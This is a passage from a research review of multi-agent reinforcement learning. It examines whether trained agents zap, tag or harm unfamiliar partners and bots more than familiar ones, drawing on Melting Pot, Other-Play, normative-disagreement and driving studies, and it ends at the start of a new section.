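Here *V* is the combined value that the agent tries to maximize, *s* is the state of the game, *x* is the agent's action, *y* is its partner's, and *ŷ* is the partner's predicted response to *x*. The last term swaps the two players, so the agent uses its own estimates to judge the outcome from the partner's side. The weight *w* controls how much the partner's outcome counts. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives a hostile policy, under which the agent tries to leave its partner worse off. The cooperative agent always uses the plus sign. A second version, the switching agent, temporarily switches to the hostile policy if its partner's actions have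 brought it less than it expected.

Morri and colleagues paired these agents either with another agent of the same kind or with a PPO agent, and added up the zaps over the whole of training. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Agent and partner | Attempted zaps | Successful zaps | Share that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, with its own kind | 11,000 ± 1,700 | 3,300 ± 600 | 30% |
| Cooperative, with PPO | 31,000 ± 18,000 | 6,000 ± 5,000 | 19% |
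| Switching, with PPO | 60,000 ± 29,000 | 12,000 ± 5,000 | 20% |

Morri and colleagues suggest that pairing agents trained with different algorithms can make their interaction more adversarial. The evidence is weak for the cooperative agent. If the ± figures are standard deviations, its rise in attempts is about two and a half standard errors, just short of the usual 5 percent significance threshold with five runs, and its rise in hits is only about 1.2 standard errors. The switching agent's increase is clearer but less informative, because that agent has a policy designed to hurt its partner.

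The experiment also doesn't test how agents treat strangers. The PPO agent learned alongside the cooperative agent from the start, so it was a familiar partner with a different learning method. The totals also include early training, when agents are still trying out actions. For a fair comparison with the Laser Tag result, Morri and colleagues would have needed to freeze the trained agents and test them with new partners, which they did not do in this game.

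The extra zaps may have been a response to the PPO agent's behavior. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. PPO agents that trained together ended up defecting. When Morri and colleagues paired one with an agent that always used the cooperative policy, the PPO agent averaged 3.7 points and its partner 0.7. If PPO agents are just as selfish in CleanUp-Lite, a partner trained with any algorithm might have reason to zap them.

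A partner's behavior can change whether a language model cooperates. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma with copies of themselves and with other large models, but they ended up defecting when paired with a smaller model that tends to defect. The comparison is loose because these models had not learned the game together by reinforcement learning. Still, if the small model had been the only outsider tested, the large models would have seemed hostile to outsiders in general.

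The cooperative agent's zap attempts nearly tripled with a PPO partner, but its hits less than doubled. Laser Tag scores reflect only successful tags, so a similar rise in attempts there could have gone unnoticed.

More zaps did not clearly make the PPO agent worse off. It collected about 100 apples with the cooperative agent and about 40 with another PPO agent, although both figures vary widely between runs. The pair's total reward was also somewhat higher with the cooperative agent, at 18 compared with 14. The cooperative agent's other actions, such as cleaning the river, may have made up for the time the PPO agent lost to zaps.

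*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports a similar pattern in another two-player clean-up game. Its agents take into account that their partners are learning too. Zapping was less frequent when these agents trained with others of their kind than when all their partners were ordinary learners. The paper attributes this to learning-aware agents teaching each other to zap less. That would be a real difference in treatment, but it develops through interaction, so the result doesn't show how agents would act when they first meet.

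### Games with a beam but no count

HarvestPatch could have provided a more direct test. In the version that McKee and colleagues used, six players collect apples that grow in patches, and a patch stripped bare never grows back. Players can tag each other with a beam, which puts the target out of play for 50 steps but doesn't directly change either player's score. But for their groups of one newcomer and five hosts, McKee and colleagues published only the newcomer's reward, not who tagged whom.

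They compared populations of one, two, four and eight agents. An agent from a population of one had played only with copies of itself, so almost any other agent would behave in ways it had never seen. In populations of eight, two randomly chosen members would pick different actions in the same situation about half the time. In mixed groups, agents from populations of one earned an average of 191.6 apples and agents from populations of eight earned 184.2, which was not a significant difference. If unfamiliar behavior provoked attacks, experience with varied partners might have affected these results.

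These rewards are a poor guide to tagging, though. A player that collects 190 apples in 1,000 steps loses about nine or ten for every 50 steps out of play. The rewards varied between runs with a standard deviation of around 30 apples, or the loss from about three tags. Newcomers could therefore have been tagged once or twice more per episode without visibly changing the averages. Tagging can also help the remaining players, because fewer of them are left to eat the apples.

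The number of maps that agents trained on did affect their rewards in mixed groups. Agents earned the most when they had trained on one map and joined a group that had trained on 10,000. They earned the least when they had trained on many maps and joined a group that had trained on one. This may be because groups trained on many maps tag newcomers less, or because they leave more apples to grow back. The rewards fit either explanation.

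Leibo and colleagues also published only payoffs for matches between agents trained separately in harsh and rich versions of Gathering, but they did describe the behavior behind them. Two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent doesn't try to tag an aggressive one, so it never gets time alone with them. On this account, aggressive agents keep tagging when they play strangers, and peaceful agents don't start even when attacked, because both carry over habits from their own training.

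## How do trained agents treat newly built bots?

Melting Pot comes closest to providing evidence on how trained agents treat bots. Several of its scenarios give agents good reason to zap the bots, but its published results are also scores, which don't show whether agents did well by playing peacefully or by zapping. The meaning of any extra zapping would also depend on how the designers made the bots behave.

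### How designers make a bot

For the first release of Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues chose rewards likely to produce the behavior they wanted from each bot. The game software registers events such as one player zapping another, and they could reward a bot for any of these events during training. For more complicated behavior, they trained a network to pursue several goals and wrote a short script that switches between them. One bot in Clean Up, for instance, cleans the river only while other players are cleaning it. They then watched each candidate play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and rejected it if it hadn't learned the intended behavior.

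For the second release, Agapiou and colleagues made aggressive bots by training them alongside agents that got extra reward for zapping. The bots themselves received only the game's normal rewards, but they became quick to zap because they trained with agents that were eager to do so. Rewarding the bots directly for zapping might have made them neglect the rest of the game. To make pacifist bots, the designers penalized every use of the beam until the bots stopped using it. A few scenarios use bots that do nothing.

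The aggressive bots are themselves trained agents. Training alongside aggressive players was enough to make them aggressive, and they stayed aggressive among players they had never met. Agapiou and colleagues don't report whether these bots zap strangers more than they zapped their training partners.

### Visitors that shoot, invade or stand still

In Commons Harvest Open, as in HarvestPatch, apples grow in patches that never recover once stripped bare. An eaten apple has a 2.5 percent chance per step of growing back if at least three others remain nearby, but only a 0.1 percent chance if just one remains. In the 2021 version, either 14 trained agents meet two bots that zap, or 10 agents meet six. In the 2022 version, five agents meet two bots, which either zap or never do. Both kinds of bot strip the patches bare, and the designers recommend zapping any bot that gets too close to a patch.

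Agents in this game could be zapping more to defend the apples. They could also be retaliating against the zapping bots, but pacifist bots give them nothing to retaliate for. If agents fired more at zappers than at pacifists, they would probably be responding to being shot at, since both kinds of bot are equally unfamiliar. The comparison should count attempted zaps rather than hits, because the zapping bots have had practice at dodging.

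Moving from two zappers to six also triples the number of strangers an agent can hit. An agent that fired at random would send 13 percent of its shots toward bots with two zappers and 40 percent with six, so a rise in that share would be meaningful only if it were steeper than this.

Territory Inside Out has five players, who paint the walls of a maze in their own colors. A painted wall rewards its owner at random, about once every 100 steps. Two hits remove a player for the rest of the episode and free all its walls for others to claim. In one scenario, four trained agents meet one aggressive bot that often invades its neighbors' territory.

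An agent that fires at the bot as the bot breaks in is defending. An agent that fires after the bot has hit it or painted over its walls may be retaliating. An agent that hunts the bot down before any attack is doing neither, though it may still gain from the walls that become free. Telling these apart would require a log of who fired first and where. The removal rate is also hard to interpret because an agent can remove the bot only once per episode, so the rate depends on when it does so. Removing the bot at step 100 gives 10 removals per 1,000 steps of shared play, while removing it at step 900 gives about 1.1.

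In Territory Rooms, each of nine players starts in a separate room. One scenario fills eight of the rooms with trained agents and the ninth with a bot that never moves, claims a wall or shoots. Shooting this bot can't be defense or retaliation. Agapiou and colleagues expect a neighbor to take over the bot's share of the territory, which may tempt others to invade. The agents could claim the bot's walls without shooting it, so shooting it would be either an attack on a player that doesn't resist or a habit from training, where every other player was a rival.

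Agents might well hit the idle bot more than anyone else, since it can't dodge. But this scenario is a weak test of how they treat strangers. If a researcher switched off one of the agents' training partners, it would stand just as still, and the others couldn't recognize it by its behavior.

### What the scores show

The main published score is the average return of the trained agents alone. Leibo and colleagues trained two versions of each learning method, one rewarded for an agent's own return and a "prosocial" one rewarded for the group's. These are the 2021 scores in Commons Harvest Open for V-MPO, the method that did best on average across the suite:

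| Rewarded for | Among training partners | With two zapping bots | With six zapping bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| Group's return | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

The selfish agents scored about 16 whoever they played with, probably because they stripped the patches themselves. Agents that acted at random scored 30 when playing with each other. Among training partners, the prosocial agents scored four times as high as the selfish ones, but most of that lead disappeared with two bots present, and with six the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones.

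Across the whole suite, Leibo and colleagues found that prosocial agents, which are trained for collective reward, often coped less well with unfamiliar players. They point out that these agents learn only to cooperate during training, so defectors can exploit them. One exception was Clean Up, where only prosocial agents learned to do much better than chance. In the suite's second release, Agapiou and colleagues again found that prosocial agents did worse overall, but they did better in several games, including Commons Harvest Open.

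Prosocial agents lost more when bots arrived, but these results don't show whether the agents held their fire, shot and missed, or drove the bots off too late to save the apples.

A higher score among bots is also hard to interpret. In the 2021 version of Allelopathic Harvest, selfish agents trained with a method called A3C averaged 63.8 points among themselves and 137.5 when four of them joined twelve bots. The bots in that scenario worked hard at planting a single color, which speeds ripening, so the four agents could have scored higher without treating anyone differently.

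In some scenarios, good play includes attacking or exploiting strangers. The 2021 version of Territory Open has a visiting bot that claims a lot of territory but seldom fires, and Leibo and colleagues write that the right response is often to zap it early. In one of their Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, two bots that always cooperate join six trained agents. The designers advise defecting against the bots but taking care not to defect against familiar partners. Prosocial V-MPO agents still averaged more points than selfish ones in this scenario (13.8 versus 10.8). The prosocial agents presumably cooperated with everyone, so a high score isn't evidence of exploitation.

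Many papers also rescale the scores, and *Bidirectional Distillation* (2025) still reports its Melting Pot results this way. In the original method, the worst agent in each scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. The best is often an exploiter, an agent trained directly on the test scenario. But when a single agent faced four aggressive bots in Territory Inside Out, the exploiter did no better than random play, and Agapiou and colleagues warn that the other agents' rescaled scores look artificially high in such cases. Subtracting one scenario's rescaled score from another's therefore wouldn't measure a difference in performance, let alone aggression.

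### Counting the bots' losses

The background per-capita return is the bots' average return, and it can show whether trained agents do well at the bots' expense. In the first release, Leibo and colleagues found that bots earned more on average beside prosocial agents, which were trained for collective reward, than beside selfish ones. This is some evidence that prosocial agents treat strangers better, although the bots may simply have had more food left.

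Leibo and colleagues left out scenarios in which trained agents outnumbered the bots, including those with two or six zapping visitors, because too few bots took part. Attacks on the idle bot in Territory Rooms would also not affect the measure, because that bot claims no walls and so earns nothing whether or not anyone zaps it.

Where bots do earn something, a tester could run the same scenario twice, once with the trained agents' beams disabled. The difference in the bots' returns would show how much they lost to zapping, directly or indirectly. Even then, a large loss for an aggressive bot might only mean that the agents defended themselves well.

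*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which 23 teams reached the final round. That round used 51 unseen scenarios, and eight teams beat the best earlier baseline. Teams whose own agents earned high returns often left the bots with low ones. The problem was worst among entries that followed hand-written rules, including the winner, whose code had a routine for telling its own players from bots. Any difference in how those entries treated their own players and the bots came from their programmers.

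Trivedi and colleagues also watched videos of the entries. In one Territory episode, two agents from the same entry removed the only bot and then shared the territory. The researchers describe this as in-group coordination that leads to antisocial behavior. It is the clearest published example of trained or programmed agents ganging up on a bot, but without a control, we can't tell whether the two agents would have done the same to a third member of their own population.

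Some learned aggression in the contest also came from extra rewards. One of the top six teams gave its Territory agents 0.75 points for capturing a wall and 1 point for killing any other agent. In training, they could kill only idle players and other agents from the same population, so they learned from this reward to kill in general rather than to target strangers.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later used the contest results to estimate each entry's abilities from its scores and from labels describing what each scenario required. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no prosocial ability, and some lower-ranked entries appeared more cooperative. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to how entries treated strangers. The ability estimates don't measure harm either, because they are based on the agents' own returns.

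A successor contest in 2024 used language models instead. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) measured how well these agents cooperated with unfamiliar co-players. The agents struggled most when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Entrants wrote code around an existing model rather than training a population together, so the agents had no training partners to compare with the strangers.

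### A selfish learner among varied bots

If agents treat bots differently because they have met so few kinds of player, more variety in training should change how they respond. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested this by training a selfish learner with bots that had different social preferences. Each bot's reward in training was

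$$\hat{r}_i \;=\; r_i \cos\theta_i + \bar{r}_{-i} \sin\theta_i$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the bot's own reward, *r̄<sub>−i</sub>* is the average reward of the other players, and the angle *θ<sub>i</sub>* sets how much the others count. At 0° the bot cares only about itself. At 75° its own reward has a weight of 0.26 and the others' reward a weight of 0.97. At −15° the bot gains slightly when others lose.

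In the two-player games, Madhushani and colleagues trained four bots at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, then froze them and trained the selfish learner against them. Players collect green tokens to cooperate and red ones to defect, then fire a beam to trigger an exchange whose payoffs depend on what each has collected. The closest thing to harm is defecting on a cooperator, since firing the beam is not an attack. After training, they froze the learner too and tested it on unseen Melting Pot bots, including steady cooperators, steady defectors and bots that retaliate.

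The learner's behavior toward these strangers depended on the game. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation earns each player 4 points, defecting always earns 2, and cooperating with a defector earns nothing. The learner tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, a player facing a cooperator gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating, while a player facing a defector gets nothing for defecting and 2 for cooperating. The learner tended to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors. If a tester had used only cooperative bots, the same training method would have looked friendly to strangers in Stag Hunt and hostile to them in Chicken.

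In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner defected against everyone. Each of its training bots had learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what its partner did. Defecting earns more reward against either kind of bot, so the learner never had a reason to cooperate during training. Some of the unseen bots rewarded cooperation and punished defection, but the learner had never met a partner like that, so it defected out of habit, whether or not this earned more reward.

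Variety didn't reliably improve scores either. These are the average rescaled scores with unseen bots, from three training runs:

| Game | Trained against varied bots | Trained against selfish bots | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |

In Chicken, the learner could respond to its partner's actions, but it still scored lower than agents trained against selfish bots. Madhushani and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to the test bots, most of which tended to defect.

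### Separating novelty from the bot's behavior

A newly built bot is unfamiliar and may be easier or harder to hit, but its play may also give agents more reason to fire, for instance if it strips apple patches or blocks a corridor. It may also shoot back, which could deter an attack or prolong a fight, while a bot that never resists is a safe target. Suppose agents in Commons Harvest Open fired 4 shots per 1,000 steps at each training partner, 6 at each pacifist bot and 10 at each zapping bot. Novelty alone can't explain the difference between the two kinds of bot, because the agents have met neither. The 2 extra shots at each pacifist bot, compared with a training partner, could come from novelty or from any other difference between them.

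Training agents with different bots and then testing each agent with all of them would separate the effect of a bot being unfamiliar from the effect of the bot itself. Melting Pot's ordinary agents never train with the bots, but its exploiters do. That practice can greatly affect returns. In the 2021 version of Territory Rooms, an ordinary A3C agent placed among eight aggressive bots averaged 27.3 points, and the A3C exploiter averaged 273.4. The published scores don't show whether the exploiter scored higher by zapping more or by zapping less.

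To measure the effect on zapping, a tester could train one exploiter with zapping bots and another with pacifists, then test each with both. Here are some invented results, in shots fired at bots per 1,000 steps:

| Exploiter trained with | Tested with zapping bots | Tested with pacifist bots |
|---|---|---|
| Zapping bots | 8 | 7 |
| Pacifist bots | 12 | 5 |

The exploiters average 6.5 shots at the bots they know and 9.5 at the others, a gap of 3. As in the harm matrix, a bot that provokes everyone equally can't create the gap. There is still some doubt about the cause, because an exploiter trained with pacifists has never been shot at, so it may shoot more at zapping bots because it never learned to avoid them.

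## Can clashing conventions cause harm without hostility?

An agent can apply the same rule to everyone and still harm strangers far more than familiar partners. For example, it might shoot anyone who enters its half of the map, when only strangers do. How often this happens depends on how each training run forms its conventions and how much those conventions differ between runs.

### How self-play settles on a convention

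Hu and colleagues illustrate the process with a game of ten levers. Two players each pick a lever without communicating, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, chance makes one of the nine slightly more successful early on. Both players then pick it more often, which makes it more successful still, and training ends with a perfect score. Another run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, so players from two different runs match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points.

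The nine levers are interchangeable, so swapping their labels leaves the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues call a relabeling of this kind a symmetry. Ordinary self-play looks for the two policies with the highest joint return, *J*(*π*<sup>1</sup>, *π*<sup>2</sup>). Their method, Other-Play, instead maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) \,\right]$$

Here *Φ* is the set of symmetries, *φ* is one of them drawn at random, and *φ*(*π*<sup>2</sup>) is the partner's policy with its labels swapped by *φ*. If an agent always pulls lever 3, its partner may now pull any of the nine, so the agent averages only 0.11 points. No relabeling moves the lever worth 0.9, so both players learn to pull it, and agents from any two runs score 0.9 together.

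Hu and colleagues introduced the term "cross-play" for pairing agents that were trained separately by the same method. They reasoned that agents that do badly in cross-play are unlikely to coordinate with agents trained in another way, let alone with people. They mainly tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give hints about color or number and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Twelve agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 with each other. Adding Other-Play, which shuffled the card colors during training, raised the cross-play average to 15.32 and barely changed the average with training partners.

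Hanabi players share one score, so an agent gains nothing by hurting its partner. One agent used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner, from another training run, took it to mean "play your second card". Playing a card out of order loses the pair one of its three lives. Both agents were doing what had earned them points in training, although the lost lives might look like sabotage to an observer.

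Low scores with strangers don't prove that conventions clash, though. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, agents from different training runs often work badly together. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that agents trained on a wider range of situations did well in cross-play on every layout. It attributes most of the usual drop in score to situations the agents had never practiced, because most layouts have one straightforward solution and few alternative conventions. In a game with a beam, a stranger's odd movements could likewise put an agent in a situation it had never learned to handle, and it might fire without following any rule about how players should behave.

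### The boundary example

In this invented example, a convention alone causes the harm. Two players share a field 20 columns wide, with apples throughout. In run 1, they learn to split the field so that the left player eats in columns 1–10 and the right player in columns 11–20. In run 2, the left player gets columns 1–6 and the right player gets columns 7–20. In both runs, each player tags the other whenever the other crosses the boundary. Training partners know where the boundary is and never cross it, so nobody tags anybody.

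Now the left player from run 1 meets a stranger, the right player from run 2. The stranger walks into columns 7–10 for apples that were always its own in training. It does this 20 times in 1,000 steps, and the left player tags it every time. The left player's raw tagging rate is 0 toward its familiar partner and 20 toward the stranger, but it applies the same rule to both. The stranger may also tag the left player for picking apples in those columns, because each player treats them as its own.

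Swapping the seats removes the conflict:

| Left player | Right player | Columns that both claim | Tags by the run 1 player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Run 1 | None | 0 |
| Run 1 | Run 2 | 7–10 | 20 |
| Run 2 | Run 1 | None | 0 |

In the last row, neither player claims columns 7–10, so the apples there go uneaten and nobody crosses a boundary. The agents from run 1 tag the stranger an average of 10 times per 1,000 steps across both seatings.

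A full harm matrix wouldn't remove this difference, because boundaries clash only between agents from different runs, and that effect stays in the familiarity gap. The gap still correctly measures how much more harm strangers suffer, but it doesn't show that the agent applies a harsher rule to them.

Dividing tags by crossings doesn't settle the question either. The agent tags the stranger on 20 of 20 crossings, but its partner never crosses in ordinary play, so the rate for the partner is undefined (0 of 0). Ordinary play therefore can't show whether the agent would spare its partner if the partner crossed.

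Clashing conventions can also reduce harm, as they would have in Laser Tag if training partners had a habit of trading tags and strangers didn't share that habit.

### Mistaking fair play for defection

In the boundary example, there is a way to behave, a test for misbehavior and a penalty. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, define a norm by these same three parts. Player *i* follows a norm *N* if it acts on the history *h* of what it has seen so far as follows:

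$$\pi_i(h) = \begin{cases} \pi_i^N(h) & \text{if } p_i(h) \text{ is false} \\ \pi_i^p(h) & \text{if } p_i(h) \text{ is true} \end{cases}$$

In the apple field, the first policy, *π<sub>i</sub><sup>N</sup>*, complies with the norm by eating on one's own side. The detector *p<sub>i</sub>* watches the boundary to check whether the other player has violated the norm, and the punishment, *π<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup>*, is firing the beam.

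Stastny and colleagues study games that allow several reasonable norms, where each player would prefer a different one. Their simplest example is Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players each choose a concert. These are the payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

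Bach gives the higher total, 5 points against 4. Stravinsky is better for whichever player does worse, who gets 2 points instead of 1. The players can also both follow the same coin toss, which gives them averages of 3 and 1.5. Economists also measure the common good by the product of the two players' average points, which is 4.5 for the coin toss and 4 for either concert. Stastny and colleagues call such measures welfare functions, and they use the term normative disagreement for what results when independently trained agents follow incompatible ones.

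Most of the experiments used a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Each agent learns a cooperative policy, which maximizes a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy, which minimizes the other player's reward. During play, it compares the rewards from the other player's actual move with the rewards from the move that player would make under the agent's own cooperative policy. If the other player seems to be defecting, the agent punishes it for a while. The welfare function was the total reward for some agents, and the total reward minus a penalty for inequality for others.

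The researchers then compared how agents did with their training partners and with strangers from other training runs. Some strangers had the same welfare function, meaning the same standard of fairness, and others had a different one. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the standard Coin Game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, strangers typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, agents did slightly worse with strangers that shared their welfare function than with training partners, and much worse with strangers that didn't.

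One of the bargaining games was an asymmetric version of the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid. They must step on a Cooperation coin together to pick it up, and one of them benefits from it more. Each Disagreement coin is red or blue, and only the player of that color can take it. The players get the highest combined payoff by always going for the Cooperation coin. A player that also cares about equality would occasionally let the disadvantaged player take a Disagreement coin. Agents that cared only about the combined payoff sometimes classed this as defection and punished it, although the other player was following an impartial idea of fairness.

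In the scores for this game, 0 represents a complete breakdown and 1 the best possible result under one of the welfare functions. An agent marked "either" can switch between the two:

| First player maximizes | Second player: total | Second player: total with equality | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Total with equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

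The same disagreement led to a score of 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. This may be because the first player benefits more from Cooperation coins. If it cares only about the total, it punishes the second player for taking Disagreement coins. If the roles are reversed, the first player would tolerate the second taking those coins, but the second never tries to, so the coins are wasted without a fight. The apple field likewise led to fights when both players claimed the same thing and waste when neither did.

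In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, agents didn't punish each other by mistake. Agents with different welfare functions kept choosing different concerts and earned nothing, but their detectors didn't classify this as defection, presumably because the other agent gained nothing from it. So a very low score with a stranger can mean that the agents punished each other or only that they failed to coordinate.

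These experiments show that mistaken punishment can happen, but not how common it is among ordinary trained agents. Stastny and colleagues built the detector and the switch to punishment into their agents, chose the welfare functions themselves and published scores instead of counts of punishments. They also tested agents without a welfare function, trained with LOLA, a method in which an agent takes into account how its actions affect what the other one learns. In Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, different runs still settled on different concerts, and their agents failed in cross-play. In the asymmetric Coin Game, most runs settled on a fairly equal split, so there was little to disagree about.

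A single mismatch can also lead to lasting conflict. Stastny and colleagues prove that this can happen in repeated games where each player follows its norm until the other departs from it once, and from then on holds the other to the lowest payoff it can. The first player's punishment departs from the second player's norm, so both punish each other permanently. If agents can tag each other with a beam, one early disagreement could produce hundreds of tags, and counting them would make the disagreement look like relentless hostility.

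### Adapting to the other player's norm

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive agent, which can follow more than one norm. It starts with one welfare function from a list and picks again if the other player seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behavior that no welfare function on its list explains. In Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, coordination broke down only if the two players' lists had nothing in common.

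The Coin Game scores show the same benefit from adapting. When a player that cared only about the total faced one that also cared about equality, they scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.91 if the first player could adapt, and to 0.69 if only the second could. Much of the harm from a clash was therefore avoidable, even between strangers. But the researchers supplied the list of norms, and the agents knew each other's rewards, which strangers usually wouldn't.

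Flexible agents can also be exploited. Suppose player 1 would accept either concert but player 2 will accept only Stravinsky. Player 1 then goes to Stravinsky and gets 2 points instead of the 4 it would get at Bach. An agent can therefore gain by refusing to adapt, as long as the others give way.

If neither player gives way, both lose. Suppose each norm is an equilibrium, so that a player can't gain by departing from it while the other follows it. Then player 1 can't average more than 2 points per round against a partner committed to the Stravinsky norm, because it would earn 2 by complying. Likewise, player 2 can't average more than 1 point against a partner committed to the Bach norm. Together they earn at most 3 points per round, compared with 4 or 5 if they agree on a norm, and in practice they may earn nothing.

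### Norms learned from punishment

Agents can also learn from experience what their group punishes. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built such agents for Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game, and for a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Every agent receives a record of who could have zapped whom and whether they did. A zap counts as disapproval, and passing up the chance counts as approval.

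Each agent trains a classifier on this record. From a single image of the scene, the classifier gives a probability *Ψ* that the group would zap in that situation. The agent then receives an extra reward, *Ω*, for punishing what the group punishes:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi \geq 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't zap} \end{cases}$$

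In the main experiments, the penalty *β* for zapping against the group's pattern was twice the bonus *α* for following it.

These rewards amplify whatever pattern of zapping arises early in training. In Allelopathic Harvest, half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, but some runs settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Agents in these groups earned more than ordinary learners because most of them planted one color, which made the berries ripen faster. They zapped about as often overall as ordinary learners, so the benefit came from whom they zapped. They became more likely to zap players that planted the wrong color or only ate berries.

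Vinitsky and colleagues don't report moving an agent from one group to another, but their design suggests what would happen if an agent from a blue-planting run joined fifteen from a red-planting run. Players take on the color of the berries they last planted, so the newcomer would turn blue and its hosts would zap it. The newcomer would also zap its hosts for planting red. Both sides would show a large familiarity gap, even though each was enforcing the same rule it enforced in training. A host that planted blue should attract zaps too, and a newcomer that switched to red should attract fewer. This differs from a handshake, which identifies an agent's population whatever it has been planting.

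Letting the newcomer keep learning might not solve the problem. Vinitsky and colleagues stop training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they kept training it in Clean Up, the group's return rose quickly and then fell. They suggest that the classifier may forget how the group treats a behavior once punishment has made that behavior rare. Freezing the classifier preserves the norm, but an agent that joins a new group then keeps using its old group's standards. The newcomer could still learn to plant red, since it loses reward when others zap it. But it would keep receiving a bonus for zapping red planters, so it might punish others for what it does itself.

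A newcomer can learn a group's norms without being punished. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that infer the rules without any sanctions. It points out that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it. An agent that can get the evidence by watching others could avoid the punishment.

Current AI models are poor at learning a community's hidden rules. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café or a clothing store, with an arbitrary hidden rule like leaving by a certain door or queuing in a zigzag. Anyone who broke the rule got a visible red X, and the newcomer also lost reward. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer had to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

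The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, managed this in 55.3 percent of episodes, although it completed 95.7 percent of the task goals. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 44.0 percent of episodes, but in 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule. Agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, with a separate agent for each rule, succeeded in at most 12.7 percent of episodes, and in 2 percent when the layout changed.

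The language models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others punished and almost nothing from seeing others comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol treated keeping its distance from members of other social groups as a rule. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but dropped it only after receiving a penalty itself. A newcomer that learns this way will collect penalties that established members avoid. Hostility can't explain these penalties in NormGym, because the software penalizes every violation automatically. The community's members follow scripts, so the experiment doesn't show how trained agents would treat the newcomer.

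### Drivers trained apart

Separate training doesn't always lead to clashing conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* compares self-play with cross-play among driving agents at a total of 48 training stages across three transfers between cities, such as from Boston to Singapore. At every stage, the two average success rates were within half a percentage point of each other. At one late stage in Singapore, both were 94.3 percent.

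The paper attributes this to the agents' shared starting point. They all began self-play with a policy that imitated human drivers in the first city, and training penalized them for straying far from it. That explanation is plausible, but the cross-play test didn't include agents trained without human data, so it can't rule out that the roads left little room for different conventions. Success rates did fall when the other cars replayed recorded human journeys. The paper suggests that the agents had learned to merge in ways that relied on other cars giving way, which replayed cars can't do.

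Collisions are a more direct measure of harm, and Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, counted them. Their agents earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Some trained by self-play alone, while others also had to stay close to a policy that imitated a small sample of human driving. These are the collision rates in new traffic scenes:

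| Human data used in training | With own kind | With replayed humans | With replayed humans, agent at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

Agents trained without human data were almost three times as likely to collide with replayed human drivers as with each other. They had nothing to gain from hitting humans, since they lost a point for any collision. Cornelisse and colleagues describe these agents as driving fast and threading through narrow gaps. Such driving can work among agents that have all learned to expect it.

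Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions with replayed humans by two-thirds, but the difference in total collisions was 1.8 percentage points with the data and 1.7 without it. Agents with the data took longer to finish their journeys, which may have given the replayed cars more time to run into them. Replayed cars also can't brake in response to an agent, so part of the remaining difference may come from that rather than from their driving conventions.

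Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents in replayed human traffic. These agents caused collisions at a rate of 0.2 to 0.3 percent in that traffic, but 0.8 to 1.2 percent when they drove among copies of themselves, which they had not encountered in training.

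## Can agents learn to recognise their own kind and turn on others?

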